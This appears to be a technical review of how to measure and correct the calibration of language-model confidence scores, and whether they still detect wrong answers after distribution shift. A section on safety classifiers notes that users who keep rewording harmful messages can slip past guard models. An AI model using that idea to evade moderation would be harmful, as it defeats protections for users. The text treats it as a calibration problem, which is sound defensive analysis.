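In Cook and Song's tests, label probabilities ranked answers fairly well but were badly overconfident. An analyst can correct such scores in two main ways. One is to remove the model's bias toward certain labels, which may change some predictions. The other is temperature scaling, which makes all the confidence scores more extreme or all of them less extreme, without changing the predictions. Either correction may fit the Flipkart data well and still be wrong for the Yelp data.

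### Measuring miscalibration with few labels

Measuring ECE accurately takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose a model gives 40 answers, each with confidence very close to 0.8, and is right 80% of the time. If the answers are split into ten bins of four, each bin's accuracy can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, never 80%. The ECE will average about 0.16 even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

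Larger samples reduce this error but don't remove it. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), resampling test sets of 500 to 4,500 texts raised the ECE by up to 0.014, even without any shift. Researchers also choose different numbers and kinds of bins, so ECE values are best compared within a study.

With a few dozen labels, the analyst can start by comparing average confidence with accuracy. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the true calibration error is at least as large as the difference between the two. It can be larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the answers have confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, even though every confidence is off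 by 0.2. The Brier score is a useful second check because it needs no bins.

### Why a model favours some labels

A classification prompt often includes a few labelled examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were common among these examples or appeared near the end. Reordering the same four film-review examples could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. GPT-3 also tended to predict words that are common on the web. On a balanced set of encyclopedia topics, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

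These preferences mostly shifted the probabilities in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" too much probability on almost every review, but it reached 94% accuracy when Zhao and colleagues required a probability of 0.68 for "positive" instead of 0.5. So the model could separate positive from negative reviews, but the 0.5 cut-off was too low.

Recent models still have such preferences on some tasks. Iqbal and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. In a set of financial news sentences, 59.5% were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0%. On TREC's question types, its average probability for every label was within about five percentage points of the label's true share.

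Replacing the label names with letters doesn't solve the problem, because models can also be biased toward certain letters or positions in a list. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) cites several studies of this effect, including one that corrects for it by rearranging the options. An analyst can test whether position affects her own prompt's predictions by reordering the labels and checking whether many predictions change.

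Probability can also be split between words with the same meaning, which Holtzman and colleagues (2021) called surface form competition. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.40, "negative" 0.25, "bad" 0.15 and "poor" 0.10. The three unfavourable words total 0.50, more than "positive". But if only "positive" and "negative" are allowed labels, the prediction is "positive" with a label confidence of 0.62. Listing the allowed labels in the prompt should help, since it makes the model less likely to use a synonym.

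### What training after pretraining does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model. Most then train it further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. Training on text prediction penalises a model for putting too much probability on the wrong next token, but rewarding the chosen answer doesn't necessarily penalise overconfidence in the same way.

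Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that GPT-4 was much better calibrated before post-training than after it.

The pattern holds for newer open models. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of three models with about 8 billion parameters each, using the probabilities of the answer tokens on CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions.

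| Model | Questions | Base accuracy | Instruct accuracy | Base ECE | Instruct ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MMLU-Redux | 77.2% | 82.5% | 0.031 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 | CommonsenseQA | 83.2% | 82.8% | 0.061 | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Redux | 65.4% | 70.9% | 0.021 | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 71.3% | 78.3% | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Ministral 3 | MMLU-Redux | 75.7% | 80.3% | 0.053 | 0.166 |
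| Ministral 3 | CommonsenseQA | 69.9% | 75.4% | 0.135 | 0.169 |

Instruction training raised accuracy in five of the six comparisons and worsened calibration in all six. For Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Redux, the ECE rose twelvefold.

Fine-tuning a model for a particular use has less predictable effects. A company made Nimble-9B by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 2,676 artificial examples of choosing from a list of options. Iqbal and colleagues gave both models the same prompts. The table includes macro-F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted equally.

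| Texts | Qwen3.5-9B F1 | Nimble-9B F1 | Qwen3.5-9B ECE | Nimble-9B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Financial news sentences | 0.749 | 0.629 | 0.168 | 0.263 |
| Hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain) | 0.487 | 0.470 | 0.340 | 0.336 |
| Question types (TREC) | 0.903 | 0.872 | 0.061 | 0.043 |

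The same fine-tuning more than halved the ECE on home-assistant requests but made it much worse on financial news, where Nimble labelled half of the neutral sentences "positive". Calibration differs even more between tasks. Qwen3.5-9B is almost perfectly calibrated on one set of texts and off by 0.34 on another.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers more kinds of confidence score, on translation, question answering and mathematics. It compares 216 combinations of model, task and score before and after fine-tuning, by measuring how well rejecting the least confident outputs raises the quality of the rest. This is closer to measuring discrimination than calibration. After fine-tuning, the results were worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, but only 90 of the changes were statistically significant.

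Token probabilities tended to rise with each round of fine-tuning, whether or not the outputs improved. In one example, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. An analyst who fine-tunes her model after testing the prompt should therefore measure its confidence again.

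### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimate label preference by checking which label the model prefers when there is nothing to classify. Their method, contextual calibration, works as follows:

1. Replace the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
2. Read the label probabilities and scale them to sum to one. Zhao and colleagues average them over "N/A", an empty input and a placeholder for a hidden word.
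3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by the one it had in step 2.
4. Scale the results to sum to one and choose the label with the highest value.

With one of their film-review prompts, the input "N/A" got a probability of 61.8% for "positive". Suppose an empty input like this gets 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative", and a real review gets 0.65 and 0.35. Dividing the review's probabilities by the empty input's gives 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93 for "positive" and 0.35 / 0.30 = 1.17 for "negative". Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.44 and 0.56, so the label changes to "negative". The review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.70 to 0.65, and the correction treats that drop as evidence that the review is negative.

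With two labels, the method subtracts a constant from the log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's:

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the review − log-odds for the empty input

Correcting for a model's preference for one label can change which predictions look most certain. Suppose the model labels one review "positive" with confidence 0.90 and another "negative" with confidence 0.85. After a correction for a preference for "positive", the first has confidence 0.79 and the second 0.93. If the preference was real, ranking by the corrected confidence is better for finding wrong answers.

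Contextual calibration improved GPT-3's and GPT-2's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues point out in a footnote that, despite its name, the method doesn't aim to make confidence match accuracy. A model with no preference between labels can still be right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.95.

Contextual calibration also depends on the empty input being neutral between the labels. Zhou and colleagues show that this assumption fails on QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When the sentence and question are both "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match. Contextual calibration reduced the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

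Iqbal and colleagues found that, even with single texts, correcting with empty inputs lowered the macro-F1 of all five models they tested without task-specific training, by 7.6 to 27.0 points on financial news and HateXplain. One possible reason is that "neutral" is a sensible answer for an empty input. Dividing by its high probability would then penalise a correct judgement as if it were a bias. An analyst whose label list includes "neutral" therefore has particular reason to be careful.

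### Corrections that use a batch of unlabelled inputs

Later methods estimate the preference from the texts the analyst wants to classify. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes replacing "N/A" with words drawn at random from those texts. A string of random words from Yelp has the vocabulary of restaurant reviews but no clear opinion. The method averages the label probabilities over several such strings.

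Batch calibration, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses complete real inputs. It averages each label's score over a batch and subtracts that average from the label's score on every input:

corrected score of label y = score of y for this review − average score of y over the batch

With one example per label in the prompt, this raised average accuracy over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for most of the gain. Contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy from 66.2% to 62.4%.

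Batch calibration assumes that the labels are evenly mixed, so it treats a higher average score for "positive" as a bias, although the batch may simply contain more positive reviews. Suppose a model with no bias gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on 90 reviews and 0.05 on the other 10. Subtracting the average log-odds moves the cut-off for "positive" from 0.50 to about 0.91. A mildly favourable review with a probability of 0.85 would then get the label "negative". A review's label also depends on which other reviews are in the batch, a limitation that *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) says the method's own developers identified.

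*Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) makes this assumption explicit. Its method, prior matching, multiplies the label probabilities by weights and then rescales the results. The weights are chosen so that the average prediction matches a stated label mix, by default an equal share for every label. On IMDb film reviews, prior matching raised the average accuracy of FlanT5, an older Google model, from 85.4% to 93.1% across many prompts and label words. The best possible weights, found with the true labels, reached 93.5%. The gap to these weights was larger, at 3.2 percentage points, on a dataset of possible duplicate questions, probably because fewer than half the pairs are duplicates.

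An analyst who knows that 70% of Yelp reviews are positive could use that figure instead. If she doesn't know the mix, she can try to estimate it, as Iqbal and colleagues did. They first averaged the model's predictions on unlabelled source texts. They then guessed a label mix for the target and multiplied each label's probability by its guessed share divided by its source average. After rescaling the results to sum to 1, they used the average of the new probabilities as the next guess, and repeated the adjustment until the guess stopped changing.

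This avoids assuming equal shares, but it assumes that examples with the same label, such as positive reviews, look the same in source and target. Iqbal and colleagues ensured this by resampling a single dataset to change only its label mix. On HateXplain, the correction reduced Jev's ECE from 0.271 to 0.254. A correction that also used labelled source examples reduced it to 0.071, so the change in label mix accounted for little of the original error.

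None of these methods can repair a poor ranking. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) points out that corrections for label preference in general shift the boundary between labels but can't change its direction. If sarcastic complaints get a higher probability of "positive" than honest praise, no single cut-off will classify both correctly.

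These corrections can also hide evidence that is useful to the analyst. If the average probability of "positive" is 0.80 on Flipkart and 0.50 on Yelp, the reviews or their label mix may differ. Batch calibration on each dataset would remove most of that difference in probability, so she should keep the uncorrected probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling changes how extreme the probabilities are, without favouring any label. It divides every log-probability by the same positive number T, the temperature, and rescales the results:

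p_T(y) = exp(log p(y) / T) / Σ exp(log p(y′) / T), where y′ runs over the allowed labels

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. At T = 2, the calculation takes the square root of each probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two labels have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the square roots are 0.990 and 0.141, so the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.990 / 1.131, or about 0.875.

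The analyst chooses T by trying different values on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest log loss, the average of −log p_T(correct label). Log loss heavily penalises giving the correct label almost no probability, so if many confident answers are wrong, the best T will be well above 1.

In tests by Kong and colleagues, temperature scaling with labelled questions from the same benchmark reduced the instruction-trained Llama's ECE from 0.253 to 0.036 on MMLU-Redux. The reduction was smaller for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, from 0.169 to 0.111.

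But temperature scaling can't expose a confident error when there are two labels. For a label confidence c, the formula becomes

log-odds of corrected confidence = (log-odds of c) / T

Temperature scaling divides by a positive number, so it preserves the order of the confidences. If a wrong answer has confidence 0.98 and a right one has 0.90, then at T = 2 these become 0.875 and 0.75, and the wrong answer still has the higher confidence. The order is the same at every temperature, so AUROC doesn't change. An analyst who can check only the 50 least confident reviews will check the same 50 before and after scaling.

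With three or more labels, the order of inputs by confidence can change slightly, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, an input with probabilities of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 has a higher confidence than one with 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, but at T = 2 their confidences become 0.49 and 0.53, which reverses the order. Each input's predicted label stays the same.

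Thresholds have to change along with the scores. A threshold of 0.90 chosen before scaling may reject almost every answer afterwards. Afrin and Shihab saw acceptance drop with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. When they fitted it on other tasks but kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose.

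### Whether a correction works on new data

Log-probability can't reveal a change in what the labels mean, and neither can a correction made without target labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that no such correction can guarantee good calibration on the target data. Suppose every target input looks the same and gets the same score, but 25% of the answers are right in one case and 75% in another. Without labels, any method must return the same confidence in both cases, so its confidence is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Any correction without target labels therefore needs an assumption about what has stayed the same.

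Afrin and Shihab also measured how often corrections help. They had language models judge whether answers were correct and state a probability, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarisation. For eight small judges, Afrin and Shihab fitted each correction on one task and tested it on another, which gave 448 transfers. The table shows the average change in Brier score and how often each correction made the score worse.

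| Correction | Labelled data used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Made it worse | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | – | 0.393 |
| Temperature scaling | one source task | −0.147 | 13% | 0.281 |
| Platt scaling | one source task | −0.052 | 34% | 0.371 |
| Platt scaling, then a label-mix correction | one source task | +0.023 | 49% | 0.439 |
| Temperature scaling | all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | 0.271 |
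| Temperature scaling | 16 target answers | −0.171 | 9% | 0.254 |

Temperature scaling transferred better than Platt scaling, perhaps because the number Platt scaling adds depends more on the accuracy of the source task. The label-mix correction, which also used unlabelled target data, did worst because real changes of task alter much more than the label mix. Using 16 labelled target answers helped more than using all the labels from the seven other tasks, but the ECE was still 0.254.

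The raw scores in this study were stated probabilities from weak models, so almost any reduction in overconfidence helped. With four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on the source data made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers. Each test had only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

Iqbal and colleagues read label probabilities directly and changed only the label mix. This shift raised the ECE of temperature-scaled scores more than that of raw scores in 31 of 35 combinations of system and dataset. Scaled scores could still be better than raw ones on the target, because the comparison is of the increase in error rather than its final level.

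Another way to recalibrate without correct labels is to measure how often a model's answers agree. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sample two answers to each question and record whether they match. They then fit a rising step function from the model's token probability to the observed rate of agreement. With this function, they can correct the confidence for a new question from a single answer. For example, if answers with a token probability of 0.9 match the other answer only 60% of the time, the corrected confidence is about 0.6.

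The fitted function reduced the average expected calibration error of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 on questions like the ones used for fitting. Using correct labels and a separately learned score reduced it to 0.051. Zollo and colleagues then fitted the function on one group of languages and tested it on another, and did the same with different mathematics and question-answering datasets.

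| Score | New languages | New mathematics set | New question-answering set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated by agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Score learned from the model's internal state | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Recalibration still helped with new languages and question-answering sets, but it was worse than no correction on new mathematics questions. The recalibrated token probability had an ECE of only 0.045 when it was fitted and tested on the same kind of mathematics questions, so the relation between token probability and agreement must have changed between the two mathematics sets. The models were reasoning models that wrote out full answers, so the errors may be larger or smaller for a one-word classifier.

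The analyst can avoid this transfer problem by fitting the function directly on Yelp reviews, since fitting it this way requires no labeled data. But two samples may agree on a wrong answer, for example if the prompt has no "neutral" label.

Kong and colleagues instead use a base model as a reference for its instruction-trained version. Suppose the instruction-trained model predicts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the rest, an average of 40%. The base model predicts 50% for every case, which is known to match the true frequency, so the instruction-trained model's average is 10 percentage points too low. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, adds 10 points to each of its predictions, raising them to 20% and 80%.

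In the full method, an optimisation program finds the smallest change that makes the two models' predictions consistent with each other. This reduced the ECE of the instruction-trained models in all six comparisons. For Ministral on MMLU-Redux, ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.022, lower than the 0.045 from temperature scaling with labels. For Llama, it fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, compared with 0.036 for temperature scaling.

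The analyst could also fit this correction on unlabelled Yelp reviews, but it would help only if the base model were better calibrated on Yelp than the model she uses. Kong and colleagues tested each correction on the benchmark they had fitted it on, so their main results don't show how often that condition holds on new data. She could check whether it holds on Yelp with a small labelled sample, which they recommend when there is no other reason to trust the reference.

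### Calibration of safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, decide whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply is harmful. Their inputs change whenever users find new topics or a company changes its chatbot. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tests how much the source of the text matters by having several guard models classify replies from ten chatbots.

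For Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, the ECE was 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies from Solar, with an average of 0.317. Llama Guard 2 had a lower average ECE, 0.248, but its values ranged from 0.058 to 0.394. So a guard model that is well calibrated on one chatbot's replies can be badly miscalibrated on another's.

The usual corrections barely helped. Temperature scaling lowered Llama Guard's average ECE to 0.290, contextual calibration to 0.286 and batch calibration to 0.313. On Llama 2's replies, batch calibration raised ECE from 0.105 to 0.217, possibly because Llama 2 refused most harmful requests. If nearly all its replies were harmless, a method designed for an even mix of labels would push some of them towards "harmful".

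These guard models are old, but newer general models have similar trouble with hateful posts. On HateXplain, Jev gave 45.5% of the posts a confidence of at least 0.9, and only 67.4% of those labels were right. Jev and two similar models gave "hate speech" an average probability of 44% to 58%, although it makes up 31% of the posts. Part of the disagreement may arise because the models had to infer from short descriptions where the dataset draws the line between hateful and merely offensive language.

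There is less evidence about messages written to deceive a classifier, and ordinary test data are a poor guide to them. Suppose 95% of ordinary messages labelled "harmless" with confidence 0.95 are harmless. Someone who keeps rewording a harmful message until it passes will submit more messages like the other 5%. Errors then make up a larger share of the accepted messages, even though the classifier and its temperature haven't changed. To calibrate a guard model for such users, its operator needs labelled examples of the messages they send.

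## Using confidence to find wrong answers on new data

Even if the analyst can't calibrate her confidence scores for Yelp, she may still be able to use them to find errors. If wrong labels on the Yelp reviews tend to have lower confidence than right ones, she could look for errors by reading the reviews with the lowest scores. To measure how well confidence separates right from wrong labels, she would need to calculate the AUROC on the Yelp reviews alone.

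When the data hasn't shifted, label confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones moderately well. Cook and Song's average AUROC was about 0.76. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, Xie and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.683 and 0.809 for their five models. Findings differ on how much of this ability remains on new data, partly because researchers define "new" differently.

### Ten changes to the input

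*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on five tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence that mentions one person twice and another once, and has to give the name that appears once. In the other tasks, it had to judge whether a price lay between two bounds, name the country a city is in (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and follow an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter.

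They then changed each task's input in two ways, picking changes that lowered the model's accuracy but kept the correct method of solving the task the same. Their test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This balance doesn't affect AUROC on average, but it provides enough errors to measure AUROC on tasks where the model is right 97% of the time.

The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's first few tokens, at temperature 1. For the original exam questions, this was the log-probability of one option letter.

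| Task | Change | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that appears once | Chinese poets' names instead of common US names | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Name that appears once | Sentence rewritten as a story with a question | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Price between two bounds | Different currency symbol | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Price between two bounds | Typos and abbreviations | 0.793 | 0.777 |
| Country of a city | Prompt template in another language | 0.796 | 0.874 |
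| Country of a city | Both example cities from Suriname | 0.796 | 0.693 |
| Exam questions | Options called "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | 0.810 | 0.707 |
| Exam questions | Extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages from the books | 0.682 | 0.626 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.682 | 0.739 |

AUROC fell in eight of the ten cases, and the average went from 0.80 to 0.72.

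Huang and colleagues also varied the size of one shift. In the city task, the prompt shows two cities with their countries and then asks about a third. With two example cities from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.903. Accuracy fell to 82% and AUROC to 0.866 with cities from Zimbabwe, and to 72% and 0.693 with cities from Suriname. So as the model made more errors, its confidence became less useful for finding them.

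The results also depend on which tokens the score includes. Counting only the tokens that contain the answer raised AUROC from 0.626 to 0.931 on the longer Harry Potter passages but lowered it from 0.739 to 0.491 on the reworded question. Temperature also had mixed effects. A temperature of 2 raised AUROC from 0.707 to 0.761 for the renamed options and lowered it from 0.770 to 0.679 for the extra option. Temperature can't reorder confidences scaled over two labels, but here it applied to every token in the vocabulary, so the order could change. Choosing the better setting in each case would have required labelled target data.

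Several of these changes alter the prompt, which an analyst can keep fixed. The unfamiliar names and longer passages are more like a move from Flipkart to Yelp. AUROC fell by 0.17 with the unfamiliar names and by 0.06 with the longer passages.

### Reading the model's internal states

Huang and colleagues looked for a better way to find wrong answers than confidence. As an LLM processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers to predict from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right.

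An ordinary probe can learn any pattern that accompanies errors in the source data, even one unrelated to how the model reaches its answer. Such a pattern may disappear or reverse on new data. In the names task, a probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.822 on the original sentences and 0.444, worse than chance, on the rewritten ones.

Their alternative uses only the parts of the hidden state that affect the answer. The main version, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

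1. Write down the steps that solve the task. For the prices, the model must check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answer yes if both are true.
2. Search for the part of the hidden state that holds the result of one step. To test a candidate, copy its contents from one input into the model's processing of another, and see whether the answer changes as the steps predict.
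3. For a new input, copy that part into several inputs that the model answers correctly. The more often their answers change as predicted, the more likely the new answer is to be right.

Suppose the new question is whether £12 lies between £5 and £10. The result of the upper-bound check is "no". If you copy that result into a question about a price that does lie within its bounds, the model's answer should switch from yes to no. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't do the check properly on the £12 question.

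Value probing is a version that takes less compute. It trains a classifier to predict the result of the step from the same part of the hidden state, and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC for eight of the ten changes. It scored 0.997 with the Chinese names, where confidence scored 0.767, and 0.931 with the examples from Suriname, where confidence scored 0.693. The advantage was much smaller for exam questions with the extra option, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770. On unchanged exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly worse than confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format, so there are few shared steps to look for.

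These methods need much more than token probabilities. The user must have an open-weight model, a set of examples that the model answers correctly, and a good idea of how it solves the task. Counterfactual simulation also runs the model several extra times for each input. The analyst could meet most of these requirements for her reviews, but she would struggle to write down the steps a model takes to decide that a review is positive.

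### An untrained score against a trained classifier

Nguyen (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about log-probability in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*. The study is about systems in which a small, cheap model answers most questions and passes the ones it would probably get wrong to a larger model. Nguyen tested the small models Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro, which has difficult exam questions with ten options each, and on TriviaQA, which has factual questions with short free-form answers.

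One score was the average log-probability of all the tokens in the model's answer. Another was the probability of "YES" when the model was asked, before answering, if it was confident it could answer. Nguyen compared both with a classifier that saw only a numerical representation of the question. It was trained on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions to predict when the model would be right. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models.

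| Score | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Probability of "YES" before answering | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Classifier trained on MMLU-Pro questions | 0.662 | 0.546 |

The classifier fell almost to chance on TriviaQA, while log-probability did better there for all three models. Nguyen concludes that log-probability transfers because it measures how the model produced its answer, whereas the classifier had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro questions were easy.

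That is a good explanation of why the classifier failed, but it doesn't show that log-probability still works after a distribution shift. TriviaQA was new to the classifier because the classifier was trained on MMLU-Pro. The log-probability score wasn't trained on any dataset, and nothing suggests that TriviaQA was less familiar to the language models than MMLU-Pro. For this score, the study only measures AUROC on two different datasets. TriviaQA was also easier, with 55% to 72% of answers correct, compared with 31% to 44% on MMLU-Pro.

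A trained predictor doesn't necessarily fail on new data either. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a probe on about 75,000 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model. Nearly all the training questions came from SQuAD, a dataset where the answer is in a given passage. They tested the probe on six other question-answering datasets without retraining it.

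| Score | Familiar datasets | Six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state after the answer | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Classifiers that read the question and answer as text | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The probe still outperformed log-probability on the new data. It had 75 times as much training data as Nguyen's classifier and used the model's hidden state after the answer, instead of the question alone. The shift may also have been milder, since all six new datasets supply a passage with each question, as SQuAD does. Log-probability's score fell by 0.07 here, as the share of right answers fell from 81% to 65%.

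### Yes-or-no verdicts on computer programs

Both of those studies score generated answers, which can take many forms. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) is closer to the analyst's situation because its models choose between two fixed labels. A model first writes a program to solve a problem. It then receives a second prompt containing the problem and its program, and must answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the program is correct. Running the program on a set of tests shows whether that answer is right.

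The experiments used two open models and two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has algorithmic problems like those in programming contests, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect programs, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is calculated from the probability of the chosen verdict.

| Model | Benchmark | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
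|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 74.4% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench | 58.3% | 0.555 |
| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | 62.8% | 0.569 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench | 61.7% | 0.597 |

On a set of problems with versions in Python, C++ and Java, gpt-oss's confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.542. An analyst who checked its least confident verdicts would have found hardly more errors than one who checked verdicts at random. This is possibly because Campos and colleagues made gpt-oss answer directly, when it normally reasons first. Letting it reason raised balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% on a small sample.

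According to the study, confidence loses almost nothing when the programming language changes. For Qwen3-Coder, the average AUROC was 0.644 when the methods used the same language for training and testing and 0.643 when they used different ones. But these averages were bound to be almost equal, because confidence needs no training apart from the choice of a temperature and both averages cover the same three test languages. Qwen3-Coder's AUROC differs by 0.12 between the two benchmarks, which is a more informative comparison.

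Campos and colleagues also adapted the causal methods to code, with mixed results. When the programming language changed, value probing's score on Qwen3-Coder fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, while an ordinary probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. For gpt-oss, the causal methods were not significantly better than the ordinary probe. When trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, the methods for Qwen3-Coder all did worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.453 and 0.485, compared with 0.552 for plain confidence.

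The part of the hidden state that controls an answer may not be good for detecting errors. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying one part from one input to another changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but that part predicted whether the verdict was right no better than random parts of the same size.

### Why harder data weaken the score

These scores largely detect how difficult the question is. Campos and colleagues had up to ten programs for each programming problem. When the programming language changed, Qwen3-Coder's trained predictors had pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73, but about 0.62 when comparing programs for the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar difference for scores based on the gap between the most probable token and a less probable one. Those scores had an average AUROC of 0.625 within questions and reached 0.757 on a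 comparable measure across questions.

This isn't a problem for an analyst who labels each review once, because she wants to know which reviews are hard. But it makes AUROC depend on the mix of easy and hard reviews. Suppose that with her prompt, the model has a confidence of 0.95 on plain reviews and labels 95% of them correctly. On reviews that mix praise and complaints, its confidence is 0.70 and it labels 60% correctly. These figures are the same on Flipkart and Yelp, but Yelp has more mixed reviews.

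| | Flipkart | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reviews | 80 | 20 |
| Mixed reviews | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.63 |

AUROC is 0.14 lower on Yelp than on Flipkart, although a given confidence is exactly as reliable as before within each type of review. On Flipkart, most right answers are on plain reviews and most errors are on mixed ones, so confidence separates right answers from errors fairly well. On Yelp, most right answers are also on mixed reviews, and their confidence is no higher than that of the errors.

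Grimbly (2026) examined this effect with real data in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered the same questions in English and in 16 African languages, with the instructions in English throughout. The score was label confidence, read from the first token of the answer. On AfriMMLU, a translated set of exam questions, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. On AfriXNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the figures were 0.78 and 0.58. In a similar comparison in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the figures for Qwen 2.5 on exam questions were 0.78 in widely used languages and 0.60 in languages with little training text.

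The models were also only half as accurate on AfriMMLU in the African languages as in English. Grimbly therefore removed the easiest English questions until accuracy was equal. The gap in AUROC then almost disappeared on AfriMMLU and reversed on AfriXNLI. On the hardest tenth of the English AfriMMLU questions, AUROC was 0.54.

When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the AfriMMLU gap remained, depending on the method. But in almost every difficulty group, the models still got more of the translated questions wrong than the English ones. The remaining gap could therefore mean that confidence is less informative in the translated languages, or just that the questions are harder for the models in those languages.

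Differences in difficulty also explain much of the disagreement between the other studies. Log-probability did better in Nguyen's study on the dataset where the models were more accurate, and it did worse in Alves and Vermeersch's study where accuracy was lower. Qwen3-Coder had lower accuracy and a lower AUROC on BigCodeBench. Two of Huang and colleagues' changes were exceptions, lowering accuracy by four or five points but raising AUROC.

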